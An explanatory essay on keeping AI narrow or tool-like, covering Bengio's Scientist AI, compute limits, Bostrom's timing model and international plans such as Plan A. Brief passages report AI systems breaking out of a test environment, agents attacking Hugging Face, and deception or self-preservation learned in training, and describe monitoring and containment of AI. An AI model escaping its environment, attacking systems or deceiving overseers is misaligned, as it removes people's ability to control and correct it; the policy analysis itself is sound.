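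Aguirre cites Drexler's model in support of what he calls composite systems. The inner workings of some components might be impossible to understand, but none of the components would be close to AGI. He wants them to communicate in a form that people understand, even if another form would be more efficient. He concedes that such systems may take more engineering effort than one huge model. Limits on compute would help by making the huge model less attractive.

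The danger is that the collection could become an agent anyway. If a planning service took over from the engineers in the battery example and chose the targets, assigned the work and judged the results, the collection would behave much like the AGI it was supposed to replace. Aguirre's speed limit partly deals with this because it applies to all the connected networks together, not to each one separately. But a smaller collection could still act as an agent, so people would have to keep making the main decisions.

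### An AI that explains but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, proposes keeping generality and intelligence but removing agency. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this design Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Current chatbots first learn to imitate what people write, then to give answers that people approve of. Bengio and his co-authors worry that imitation could teach an AI human drives such as self-preservation, and that seeking approval could teach it to deceive. They would instead train an AI only to explain what it observes.

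Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The inference machine weights each theory by its probability instead of relying only on the most likely one.

An example shows why this matters. Suppose that an AI agent at a company asks to run a program that deletes files. Scientist AI considers two theories:

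- The program deletes only old copies. This theory has a probability of 90%, and if it is true, the chance of serious harm is 0.1%.
- The program also deletes live data. This theory has a probability of 10%, and if it is true, the chance of serious harm is 80%.

The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 8%. If the company accepts a risk of at most 1%, the system blocks the action. An AI that considered only the more likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and allowed it.

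Bengio and colleagues see three main uses for Scientist AI. It could act as a guardrail for other AI, help human researchers by proposing theories and designing experiments to test them, and help people work out how to build superintelligence safely, or whether to build it at all. They consider this last task too dangerous to attempt with agents.

A system that only makes predictions can still influence the world. Its forecast of an election winner, for example, might change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in an imaginary world where it didn't exist or had no effect. That would remove the incentive to favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

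Scientist AI is therefore very different from narrow AI. It could know as much as an AGI about medicine, physics and human behaviour, and Aguirre's scheme would place it in RT-2 if nobody could easily turn it into an agent. The two plans also conflict over compute. Bengio and colleagues expect their system to become safer and more accurate with more compute, which should bring it closer to the single best solution to its training. Aguirre's compute limits would still apply to it, so if Bengio and colleagues are right, the limits might one day stop people from building the safest version of the design.

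### LawZero's progress

Bengio founded a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It then had 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it about C$300 million to pay for more researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the shares as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. Anthropic raised more than 200 times the combined amount when it sold shares to the public two months later.

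The main scientific result so far is theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal safety case in July, which depends on two features of the training:

- **The AI learns to separate facts from claims.** It treats a sentence on the internet as evidence that somebody wrote it, and not as evidence that it is true. It can then learn from what people write without adopting their goals and opinions.
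- **The AI gets no reward for the effects of its answers.** LawZero calls this consequence invariance. Training rewards the AI only for how well its theories explain the data, so it never learns that a false answer can be useful.

To do serious harm, the system would have to give many false answers that fitted together, and its training would penalise each of them. LawZero concludes that, under stated assumptions, the chance of accidentally training a dangerous system is extremely small. But the argument covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, ordinary errors or agents built on top of the predictor. The last of these matters because LawZero is now working on agentic extensions.

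Experiments still have to show whether the assumptions hold in a real system. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed papers but no finished, usable model. One paper tested whether existing language models could detect changes to their own internal activity. In July, Nvidia donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI, according to LawZero (2026). Eighteen months after its launch, LawZero had a detailed design, an argument for its safety and the money to start building, but had not yet shown that Scientist AI could compete with ordinary models.

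While his team works, Bengio wants companies, governments and the laboratories' own employees to stop developing ever more capable AI, as he told CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

### What could tools achieve?

Advocates of tool AI think it could provide most of the benefits people hope to get from AGI. Aguirre argues that medicine and science already have plenty of human experts, who mainly need better instruments. Good prediction software could help biologists develop treatments faster without replacing them.

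AlphaFold is Aguirre's best evidence. It is better than people at its task, and he notes that its developers used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4. That is millions of times below his training limit, so even a much stricter limit would allow similar systems. However, predicting a protein's structure is only one step towards a medicine. Researchers still have to find a drug that works and test it on patients, and AlphaFold's success doesn't show that narrow AI can speed up every step as much.

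Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that most AI models for science come from universities and governments, whereas companies dominate general-purpose AI. Much of this scientific work could presumably continue if the companies had to stop pursuing AGI. But companies lead in some scientific fields, such as weather forecasting, and some promising tools for science are not narrow. For example, the report says researchers validated Google's AI Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses, in three areas of biomedicine, and this tool runs on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. It is better evidence for tool AI, with scientists deciding which hypotheses to test, than for a rule that allowed only narrow systems.

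There is less evidence for Scientist AI. LawZero (2025) expects it to be useful in drug discovery and received a Gates Foundation grant to help develop it, but Scientist AI has not yet produced a discovery.

Aguirre expects that, under the limits, AI companies would compete to make smaller models better and more specialised instead of making models bigger. A company might use half its compute for general training and the other half for training in one field, which could produce a system with superhuman skill in that field and nearly human ability elsewhere. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of Google DeepMind, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of strong growth if developers kept refining them. Webb's estimate is an informed opinion, but newer models have made it easier to believe.

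Workers might also do better with tools. Aguirre cites models by the economist Anton Korinek and his colleagues, in which productivity and wages both rise as AI automates more parts of people's jobs, until AI can replace people entirely. Wages then collapse while productivity keeps rising. Stopping before that point would preserve many of the economic gains and most people's incomes, though Aguirre still expects tools to displace many workers.

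Aguirre also proposes that governments run an "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI instead of a Manhattan Project for AGI. It would pay for secure chips, mathematical proofs that software does what it should, and scientific research with AI. A country could use these to defend itself against cyberattacks without making its rivals fear it was about to build a superintelligence.

Aguirre admits that cures for many diseases would take longer without AGI, and he considers this a real drawback. He accepts the delay because people could still choose to build AGI once they know how to do it safely, whereas building it too early may mean losing control permanently. The delay would be hardest on patients who are already ill, some of whom would die before the slower research could help them.

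## Can AI be kept narrow, and what would be lost?

A ban on AGI would have to last for years, and some critics doubt that it could, because companies and armies would keep finding reasons to give their tools more autonomy. Others think a ban would give up too much, because general models are becoming useful in science and people will die of diseases that an AGI might have cured.

### Why companies turn tools into agents

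The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI agents will outcompete tool AIs because they get more done and become more intelligent.

The argument about productivity relies on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose a report takes ten hours, eight to write and two to check. A tool that writes 100 times faster cuts the total to just over two hours, and people spend nearly all of that time checking. If the company stops checking, the report takes about five minutes. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as the tool gets better.

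Keeping a person in charge also doesn't guarantee safety, because people can become worse at checking a tool and check it less when they trust it. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first the person chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

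Gwern argues that agents also have an advantage in intelligence, because they can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool by limiting itself to answering questions. But this assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had not. The proof also doesn't show how big the advantage is. Much of an agent's knowledge comes from training on fixed data, and a tool that used the same model would have that knowledge too.

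Events since 2025 mostly support Gwern. According to Aguirre, companies informally called 2025 the "year of the agent", and during 2026 Claude led a growing share of Anthropic's research under human supervision. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies are building agents because users want them. It adds that developers may also get agents unintentionally, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it take more initiative. For example, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

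The best reply is that a law can change the incentives, since a company that gives up agents loses far fewer customers if its competitors must do the same. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the spread of agents, though he expects the pressure to remain. Enforcement would be hardest for models that people can download. Anyone with the weights of a capable chatbot can write a short program that carries out its suggestions and asks it what to do next. A ban on agents would therefore also have to limit the release of general models that people could easily turn into agents.

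### Specialist work by general models

If specialised systems did all the best scientific work, banning AGI would cost science little. But in some fields general models have overtaken them.

Mathematics offers the clearest comparison between narrow and general AI. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days. A year later a version of the general-purpose Gemini solved five of the six in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and the official graders confirmed its score. OpenAI claimed the same score for one of its models, but it had recruited the graders itself.

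Google DeepMind has also used both kinds of system to look for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers. AlphaTensor, which it built for this purpose in 2022, improved on the best known method for four-by-four grids only in binary arithmetic. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to write programs and tests them automatically, found a method that also works for complex numbers. It needs 48 multiplications instead of 49, and anyone can check the result with algebra.

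Results in biology are harder to check. Insilico Medicine used AI built for drug discovery to find a treatment for a fatal lung disease. In a trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. But the trial had only 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, so a larger one could overturn the result.

Among more general systems, Google's AI Co-Scientist proposed an explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria, which a team at Imperial College London had already confirmed but not published. But an earlier paper by the team contained part of the answer, so it is debatable how much of the explanation the system produced independently.

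Narrow systems seem to do best when data is plentiful and success is easy to measure, as in predicting protein structures. General models are more useful when a scientist has to connect results from different fields or write new software. They can also operate narrow tools. A rule that allowed only narrow AI would forbid AlphaEvolve, while Aguirre's rules might allow it if it could do nothing except write programs and submit them to a fixed test.

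### Dangerous narrow AI

Narrow AI can still be dangerous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that specialised systems could spread the ability to make new biological weapons, control huge swarms of drones or destabilise politics.

The main worry is biological design tools, models that learn from the sequences and structures of proteins or genes and propose new ones. Researchers use them to design enzymes and vaccines, but someone could also use them to make a toxin or a virus more harmful. Rules designed for AGI, even a perfectly enforced ban, would miss most of these tools because they cover one subject, do nothing without instructions and need relatively little compute.

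This objection shows that governments need separate rules for dangerous tools, but not that AGI is just as safe. A design tool can't decide to attack anyone, and its user still needs a laboratory and the skill to make what it designs. Governments can restrict the most dangerous training data and require companies that sell DNA to check customers' orders. A general model could make these tools more dangerous by guiding an inexperienced user through the practical steps, so limiting general models should also reduce the risk from these tools.

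Aguirre considers the risks of tool AI governable, like those of other powerful technologies, but this may be too optimistic about biology. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also want to stop AGI, but they expect that for some new technologies, possibly including biological weapons, attacking will be cheap and defending very difficult. During a long ban on AGI, people would face that danger without any help an AGI might have given with defence.

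### How better training weakens a compute limit

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have banned DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

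Any limit like this weakens as developers learn to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a model that needs r times the permitted amount will fit under the limit after log r / log g years. A model that needs ten times the limit will fit after 1.3 years if training becomes six times as efficient each year, or after 2.1 years if it becomes three times as efficient.

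The sixfold figure is the central estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then compared models of different sizes trained with the same methods to see how much capability extra compute adds, and attributed any improvement beyond that to better algorithms or data.

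The weak point is the comparison between sizes, which uses only twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama. The first generation implies a fivefold yearly gain, the second fourfold and the third twentyfold. Ho and colleagues don't know why the third is so different. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. If they track the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable, the central estimate rises to ninefold.

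MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each level of capability, it tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach that level. That minimum falls about sixtyfold a year on a weighted average across the levels, though the median is sixteenfold. After considering other evidence, the post estimates twentyfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

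| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Time until a model needing 10 times the limit fits | Time until a model needing 1,000 times the limit fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the MIRI author's range | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | Older estimate, covering 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI author's overall view | 9 months | 2.3 years |
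| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 7 months | 1.7 years |
| 200-fold | High end of the MIRI author's range | 5 months | 1.3 years |

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress deserve the least trust. Under one way of selecting the data, MIRI's method gives yearly gains from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold, depending on the level of capability. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. Newer models may also have been trained on more material like the benchmarks. Reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute when they answer. Aguirre's separate limit on running speed would restrict that use.

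MIRI's estimate is also for catching up with a capability that somebody has already reached, when latecomers can copy the leader's methods and train on its models' answers. That makes it relevant to the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, which is low enough to ban the training of models like those that already exist. It is less relevant to a limit meant to prevent something nobody has built, because progress would probably be slower with no leader to copy.

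A compute limit might also slow the efficiency research that undermines it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past research, which found that the biggest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most of the gain in efficiency may come from better data rather than new algorithms. If developers use large models to produce some of that data, a limit on large models would slow this source of progress too.

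But slower progress could still be fast. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year on their scale if compute stayed fixed. The most capable models have been improving by 0.55 points a year. So if research carried on as before, freezing compute would slow progress by a bit less than half. A jump like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take about two years instead of one.

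AI that does AI research would make the problem much worse. If algorithmic progress became twice as fast, a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a more extreme case, in which software improves itself so quickly that hardware limits hardly matter. A compute limit is therefore most useful if governments adopt it before AI can do most of this research.

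Governments could lower the limit every year to compensate. If training became six times as efficient each year, Aguirre's limit would have to fall below the compute used for GPT-4 after a little over two years. AlphaFold used so little compute that it would still be legal for more than eight years, but larger scientific models would reach the limit much sooner. Scher and colleagues worry that inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary home computers. Sudden advances are another problem, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

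They therefore want to ban some AI research as well, although they dislike the idea. They hope to keep the ban narrow, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, and think perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work. The boundary would be hard to draw, because a better way to train neural networks can improve a protein model as well as a chatbot. But without some limit on research, a compute threshold mainly provides a delay, of a few years on the central estimates, which is useful if governments have a plan for that time.

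### What would waiting cost?

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, and a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years. If superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, building it gives a life expectancy of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%. If a safe superintelligence added only 20 years, x would have to be below 33%.

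This compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but most supporters of a ban would allow it once it was safe. Bostrom therefore also works out how long to wait. Let p be the risk of catastrophe, s the fraction of that risk that a year of safety work removes, m the share of people who die each year and L the life expectancy after a successful launch. In his basic model, waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as

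1 + s × p × L > m × (1 − p) × L

The left side is the year people live while they wait, plus the benefit of a safer launch. The right side is the loss from people who die before the launch. Bostrom sets m at 1/40 and L at 1,400 years. If the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the left side is 29 and the right side is 28, so waiting is only just worthwhile.

The best delay depends heavily on these inputs. The table below assumes throughout that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The second column gives Bostrom's results, and the other columns each change one of his assumptions.

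| Risk of catastrophe today | Bostrom's assumptions | Life expectancy after launch is 60 years | 0.8% of people die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years | 20 years |

The last column matters because Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. The model converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.8% of the world's population. The death rate of people alive today would rise as they aged, so the best delay would be somewhat shorter than the table shows. But even someone who cares only about people now alive, and expects AGI to cure ageing, could reasonably support a pause of several years if the risk is 20%.

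The speed of safety research matters just as much. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that if safety never improves, it is best to launch immediately even at a 95% risk, because waiting achieves nothing. But with a 3% annual discount rate, which gives less weight to the distant future, it is best never to launch at a risk of 50% or more unless safety improves. A long ban therefore makes most sense for people who think alignment is hard but that researchers can make steady progress on it without an AGI to study.

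Like Aschenbrenner, Bostrom would often build AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He expects safety research to move fastest once there is a finished AGI to study. His approach conflicts with building only narrow AI, and it requires developers to recognise when they have reached AGI and to keep control of it. Scher and colleagues would stop earlier because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones.

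Bostrom's calculations also leave out future generations. If they count, extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and even a long delay could be worth a small reduction in the risk. In replies to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people. Leaving out future generations largely explains why a 10% risk leads to such different conclusions. Scher and colleagues consider it unacceptable, while under Bostrom's basic assumptions it is low enough to justify launching immediately if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year.

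The mathematician Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would never accept a substantial risk of dying soon in exchange for a chance to live for a thousand years. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. But Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to lose from a delay, and that a young and healthy majority might vote to wait at their expense.

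Narrow AI could reduce the harm of waiting for AGI. Bostrom calculates that if medicine slowed age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for AGI would carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He doubts that AI short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. But treatments designed by an AGI would presumably need trials too, and his model assumes that death rates fall as soon as AGI is launched. If death rates took ten years to fall, many of the people who died during a short delay would have died even without it.

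## Can an international programme and narrow AI be combined?

Governments could run a joint AGI programme and still leave narrow AI to everyone else, as they would under MAGIC. Later plans combine the two in other ways. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and colleagues, begins with a ban and later adds a joint laboratory. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (2026), William MacAskill proposes that an international project control only the most dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a deal, Plan A, under which dozens of companies could build AGI but nobody could build superintelligence until about 2040.

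### A ban first, a joint laboratory later

Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, had also helped write the MAGIC proposal. *A Narrow Path* has three phases:

- **Phase 0, safety.** Countries pass laws meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The laws ban AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of the environment it runs in, and AI whose abilities its developers can't reliably limit in advance. Developers need licences for more capable models, and regulators limit how generally intelligent those models can be.
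- **Phase 1, stability.** Countries set up international institutions so that rivalry doesn't undo the national bans. These include a commission to oversee the rules, a tribunal, and a joint laboratory called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD).
- **Phase 2, flourishing.** Researchers work out how to measure intelligence and predict what an AI will be able to do. Developers then use this science to build powerful AI that people can control.

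Narrow AI stays legal throughout. AlphaFold, for example, doesn't improve other AI, can't escape and has one well-understood ability. The best general systems of 2026 would conflict with the bans. Claude's research work at Anthropic would break the first, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face would break the second.

This order lets one country start alone, before governments have agreed on who would run a laboratory or own its results. But limits on compute would be hard to maintain for 20 years. Even if training became only three times as efficient each year, a given ability would need about 3.5 billion times less compute by the end. Unless the bans greatly slowed this progress, regulators would have to rely more on the bans than on the compute limits.

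In September 2026, Miotti called on governments to prohibit superintelligence, a measure already in Phase 0. A government could agree to this prohibition without joining GUARD. The prohibition is also narrower than a ban on AGI, because it would allow general AI about as capable as people unless other rules forbade it.

### Restricting only the dangerous abilities

MacAskill thinks the most worrying thing an AI can do is AI research, because it could set off an intelligence explosion. Developers could then move quickly from an AGI they can easily control to a superintelligence they can't.

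His project would therefore have a monopoly only on training runs that meet two conditions. The run must use more than a set amount of compute, and it must aim at AI that could meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or produce something catastrophic such as an engineered pathogen. A company could train an enormous model to forecast the weather, which meets only the first condition. It could also train a small model to design viruses, which meets only the second, so this plan, like a ban on AGI, would need separate rules for such tools.

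MacAskill describes two ways to enforce the monopoly. The first is to require companies to get permission for any run above the threshold, as in his Intelsat plan. They would get it if they were trustworthy, accepted oversight and agreed not to make AI much better at automating AI research. The second is for governments to allow runs without permission but ban large models that are much better at automating AI research. He considers the first method more restrictive and the second riskier, because a company might find out only after months of training that it had built an illegal model. Regular audits during training and placing the project's supervisors inside the company would help. MacAskill thinks this oversight is practical because only a handful of companies can afford runs this large.

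He also wants governments to speed up "artificial wisdom", his term for AI that helps people cope with rapid change. It could forecast events, compare policies, think through ethical problems, find agreements that benefit both sides and teach officials about new technology. Governments could pay for these tools with grants or prizes, or promise to buy them before they exist. Sharing the tools might reduce racing, because countries outside the project would get many of the benefits without building their own frontier AI. Some would even be worth giving to a rival. An AI that finds mutually beneficial treaties, for example, is more useful if both sides have it.

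### Can one model's abilities be separated?

One reader asked how MacAskill would define AI that can meaningfully do AI research. MacAskill's note compares the problem to financial fraud, which is illegal even though no law describes every form of it. The comparison is reasonable for a company that knowingly cheats. But courts can punish fraud after it happens, whereas an intelligence explosion may be impossible to undo.

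The line has also become harder to draw since Forethought published the note in January 2026. Claude has since come to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, so today's best models probably already count as meaningfully automating it. The project would have to take this ability away from companies rather than prevent them from getting it. MacAskill expects companies to have little reason to cheat, because they could still make large profits from other AI. This argument was more convincing before AI began to speed up the companies' research.

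Some of the helpful abilities are also useful for AI research. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas for improving its models, ten of which would work, and enough chips to test ten. If it chooses at random, it will find one improvement on average. If it uses a forecasting tool and half the ideas it picks work, it will find five. A tool that is good at forecasting in general could make AI research five times as productive in this example, even if it can't write code.

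In the benchmark results that Ho and colleagues combined into a single scale, models that do well on one test usually do well on others. But developers have mostly been trying to improve all abilities at once, so these results don't show what would happen if they tried to separate them. Developers could leave research on machine learning out of the training data or train a model to refuse such work. The model would still learn to program and reason, though, and Forethought lists the danger that somebody else could fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one.

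It might be easier to restrict what companies do with a model than what the model can do. Inspectors could check whether AI was designing and running experiments on a company's research computers, regardless of what the same model did for customers. Amodei has proposed a rule of this kind, which would impose a wait before a model can help build its successor. But a rule like this wouldn't restrain someone who stole the model's weights.

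MacAskill's proposal to speed up helpful AI doesn't depend on separating the abilities so cleanly. A government can pay for better forecasting or negotiation software even if the underlying model is also good at AI research. The government could start now, without a treaty or joint project.

### Plan A: many developers under one ceiling

*AI 2040* follows *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which the race to superintelligence ended in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is what its six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, would like to happen instead, though they don't expect it to. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, report that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%.

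The scenario imagines an American president who makes good decisions and other governments that pursue their own interests. Without a deal, AI would have taken over all AI research in 2030. The outline below draws on ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Scott Alexander, who wrote *Introducing Plan A*, also wrote a small part of the scenario.

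| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to pause the development of new models. People can still use existing ones. |
| By 2030 | Most of the world's countries join. |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together. |
| Mid-2030s | The ceiling stops rising when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. |
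| 2035–2039 | These AIs help researchers to solve alignment. |
| From 2040 | Governments hand AI control of functions such as nuclear weapons, and development of superintelligence begins. |

Plan A limits how capable AI can be, but not how general. It allows AI as capable as the best experts, which is AGI by most definitions, so it is not a plan for narrow AI.

The first of Kokotajlo's four principles is to buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion. The second is complete openness about research, with companies publishing how they train their models and what they are doing in their research clusters, while customers' conversations stay private. The third is to spread AI widely, which he expects to follow from the first two, because other companies can catch up if nobody races ahead or keeps secrets.

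The fourth principle is that countries should be able to reverse what they have done. Because the world would keep making chips during the slowdown, if the deal collapsed, a new race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before and go even faster. The countries would therefore destroy the data centres built since the deal, an arrangement that *AI 2040* calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

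That promise may be hard to keep. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the rest live on a "citizen's dividend" paid for by AI. Destroying the newer data centres would destroy much of the economy. This would give every country a strong reason not to break the deal, but a government might not believe that its rival would go through with the destruction.

Growth during the slowdown would still be very fast by ordinary standards, with the economy roughly doubling every year. The countries would cap growth at about that rate to preserve the balance of power. Alexander explains that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years, assuming they started level. He also imagines a cure for cancer by 2035. If expert-level AI could do this, Plan A would avoid much of the harm from waiting that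 Bostrom counts, but these benefits are forecasts and may not arrive.

### Why not a single project?

The AI Futures Project expects that even if a developer solved alignment, a tiny group of people, or one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. The AIs would offer this group options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. Kokotajlo adds that a president can't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, but could use superintelligence to win every kind of political struggle.

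Kokotajlo expects AI to become an ordinary product if many developers are at the same level. Companies would have to publish the values they train into their models, much as food companies list ingredients, and customers could choose a different model.

His examples are mostly chief executives and presidents, and an international board would be harder for one person to capture. But the objection also applies to MacAskill's Intelsat plan, because the United States could win every ordinary vote and would host half the computers. It applies less to a project in which no country has a majority and several can stop the work.

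The disadvantage of Plan A is that many more developers would have AGI. If thirty developers each had an independent 1% chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 26%. Plan A relies on containment to keep both the risk and the damage small. Alexander describes data centres with internet connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor each system and report suspicious behaviour to humans. He accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the ceiling has to be below that level.

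### Objections to Plan A

Some critics think the deal leaves the main political problem unsolved. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that two countries can fear the same disaster and still disagree about which of them should be more powerful. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which is what Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that protected the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Alexander gives Plan A's concession to China as a reason to expect China to agree, since it could turn a losing race into a tie. Kokotajlo answers that American leaders should want a deal anyway, because AI could turn on its own developers or end American democracy.

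The rules may also depend too much on power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage in which countries ban a training method everywhere if most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The critic concludes that the deal only lets governments see what others are doing and then threaten them. The criticism of how new bans would be made is fair, but the shared ceiling on capability would bind both countries from the start.

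In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter warned that researchers working openly might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter would restrict advanced research to people with security clearance and have American and Chinese officials work in each other's laboratories. Others replied that Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, that most of this progress depends on large amounts of compute, and that secrecy would let either government run a dangerous algorithm without the other knowing. Openness makes it harder for governments to cheat but easier for everyone else to misuse the research, so the choice between openness and secrecy depends on how likely such an algorithm is.

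Several people compared the proposed controls on chips to a surveillance state. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander replies that the controls resemble American rules for medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers must register and accept inspections. He guesses that the controls would raise chip prices by a few percent. The comparison with medicines fits factories and data centres, but it would fit less well if ordinary computers became powerful enough to train dangerous AI.

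In Semafor's *View*, Reed Albergotti likes Plan A's optimism about growth but says it reads a bit like a fairy tale about world leaders. A reader of the AI Futures Project's own blog raised the more specific problem that the US government might take over the AI companies. Voters dislike the companies, and the reader thinks existing law would allow a takeover. A president who believed that superintelligence was dangerous enough to justify a deal with China might well not leave it in private hands. Plan A could then become two national projects under a treaty, with much of the concentrated power that it is meant to avoid.

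### Comparing the plans

| | *A Narrow Path* | Differential AI development | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build general AI? | Licensed developers, up to a limit; later, a joint laboratory | Companies, except for large models that automate AI research or could cause a catastrophe, which only the project may build | Companies in many countries, up to a shared ceiling |
| What stays open to everyone? | Narrow AI and less capable general models | Most AI, with public money for the most helpful kinds | The use of expert-level AI, and the research behind it |
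| What ends the restriction? | A science that lets people predict and control powerful AI, after about 20 years | No fixed condition; the Intelsat plan requires permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045 | Confidence that alignment works, in about 2040 |
| What if alignment is not solved? | The limits stay | The project has to decide whether to stop | The pause can continue for as long as the deal lasts |

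The last row matters most to anyone who thinks alignment is very hard. MacAskill's differential approach gives the least protection there, because it specifies who may build the most dangerous AI but not whether they should build it.

Plan A lets countries extend the pause indefinitely, but Alexander gives several reasons why they might not be able to. Arms treaties collapse, he notes, citing New START, which Russia and the United States let expire in 2026. Inspectors might also miss about 1.5% of existing chips, though Plan A estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn those into a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small to find. If a decade of alignment research failed, the world would be left with expert-level AI in many countries and a deal that was getting harder to enforce.

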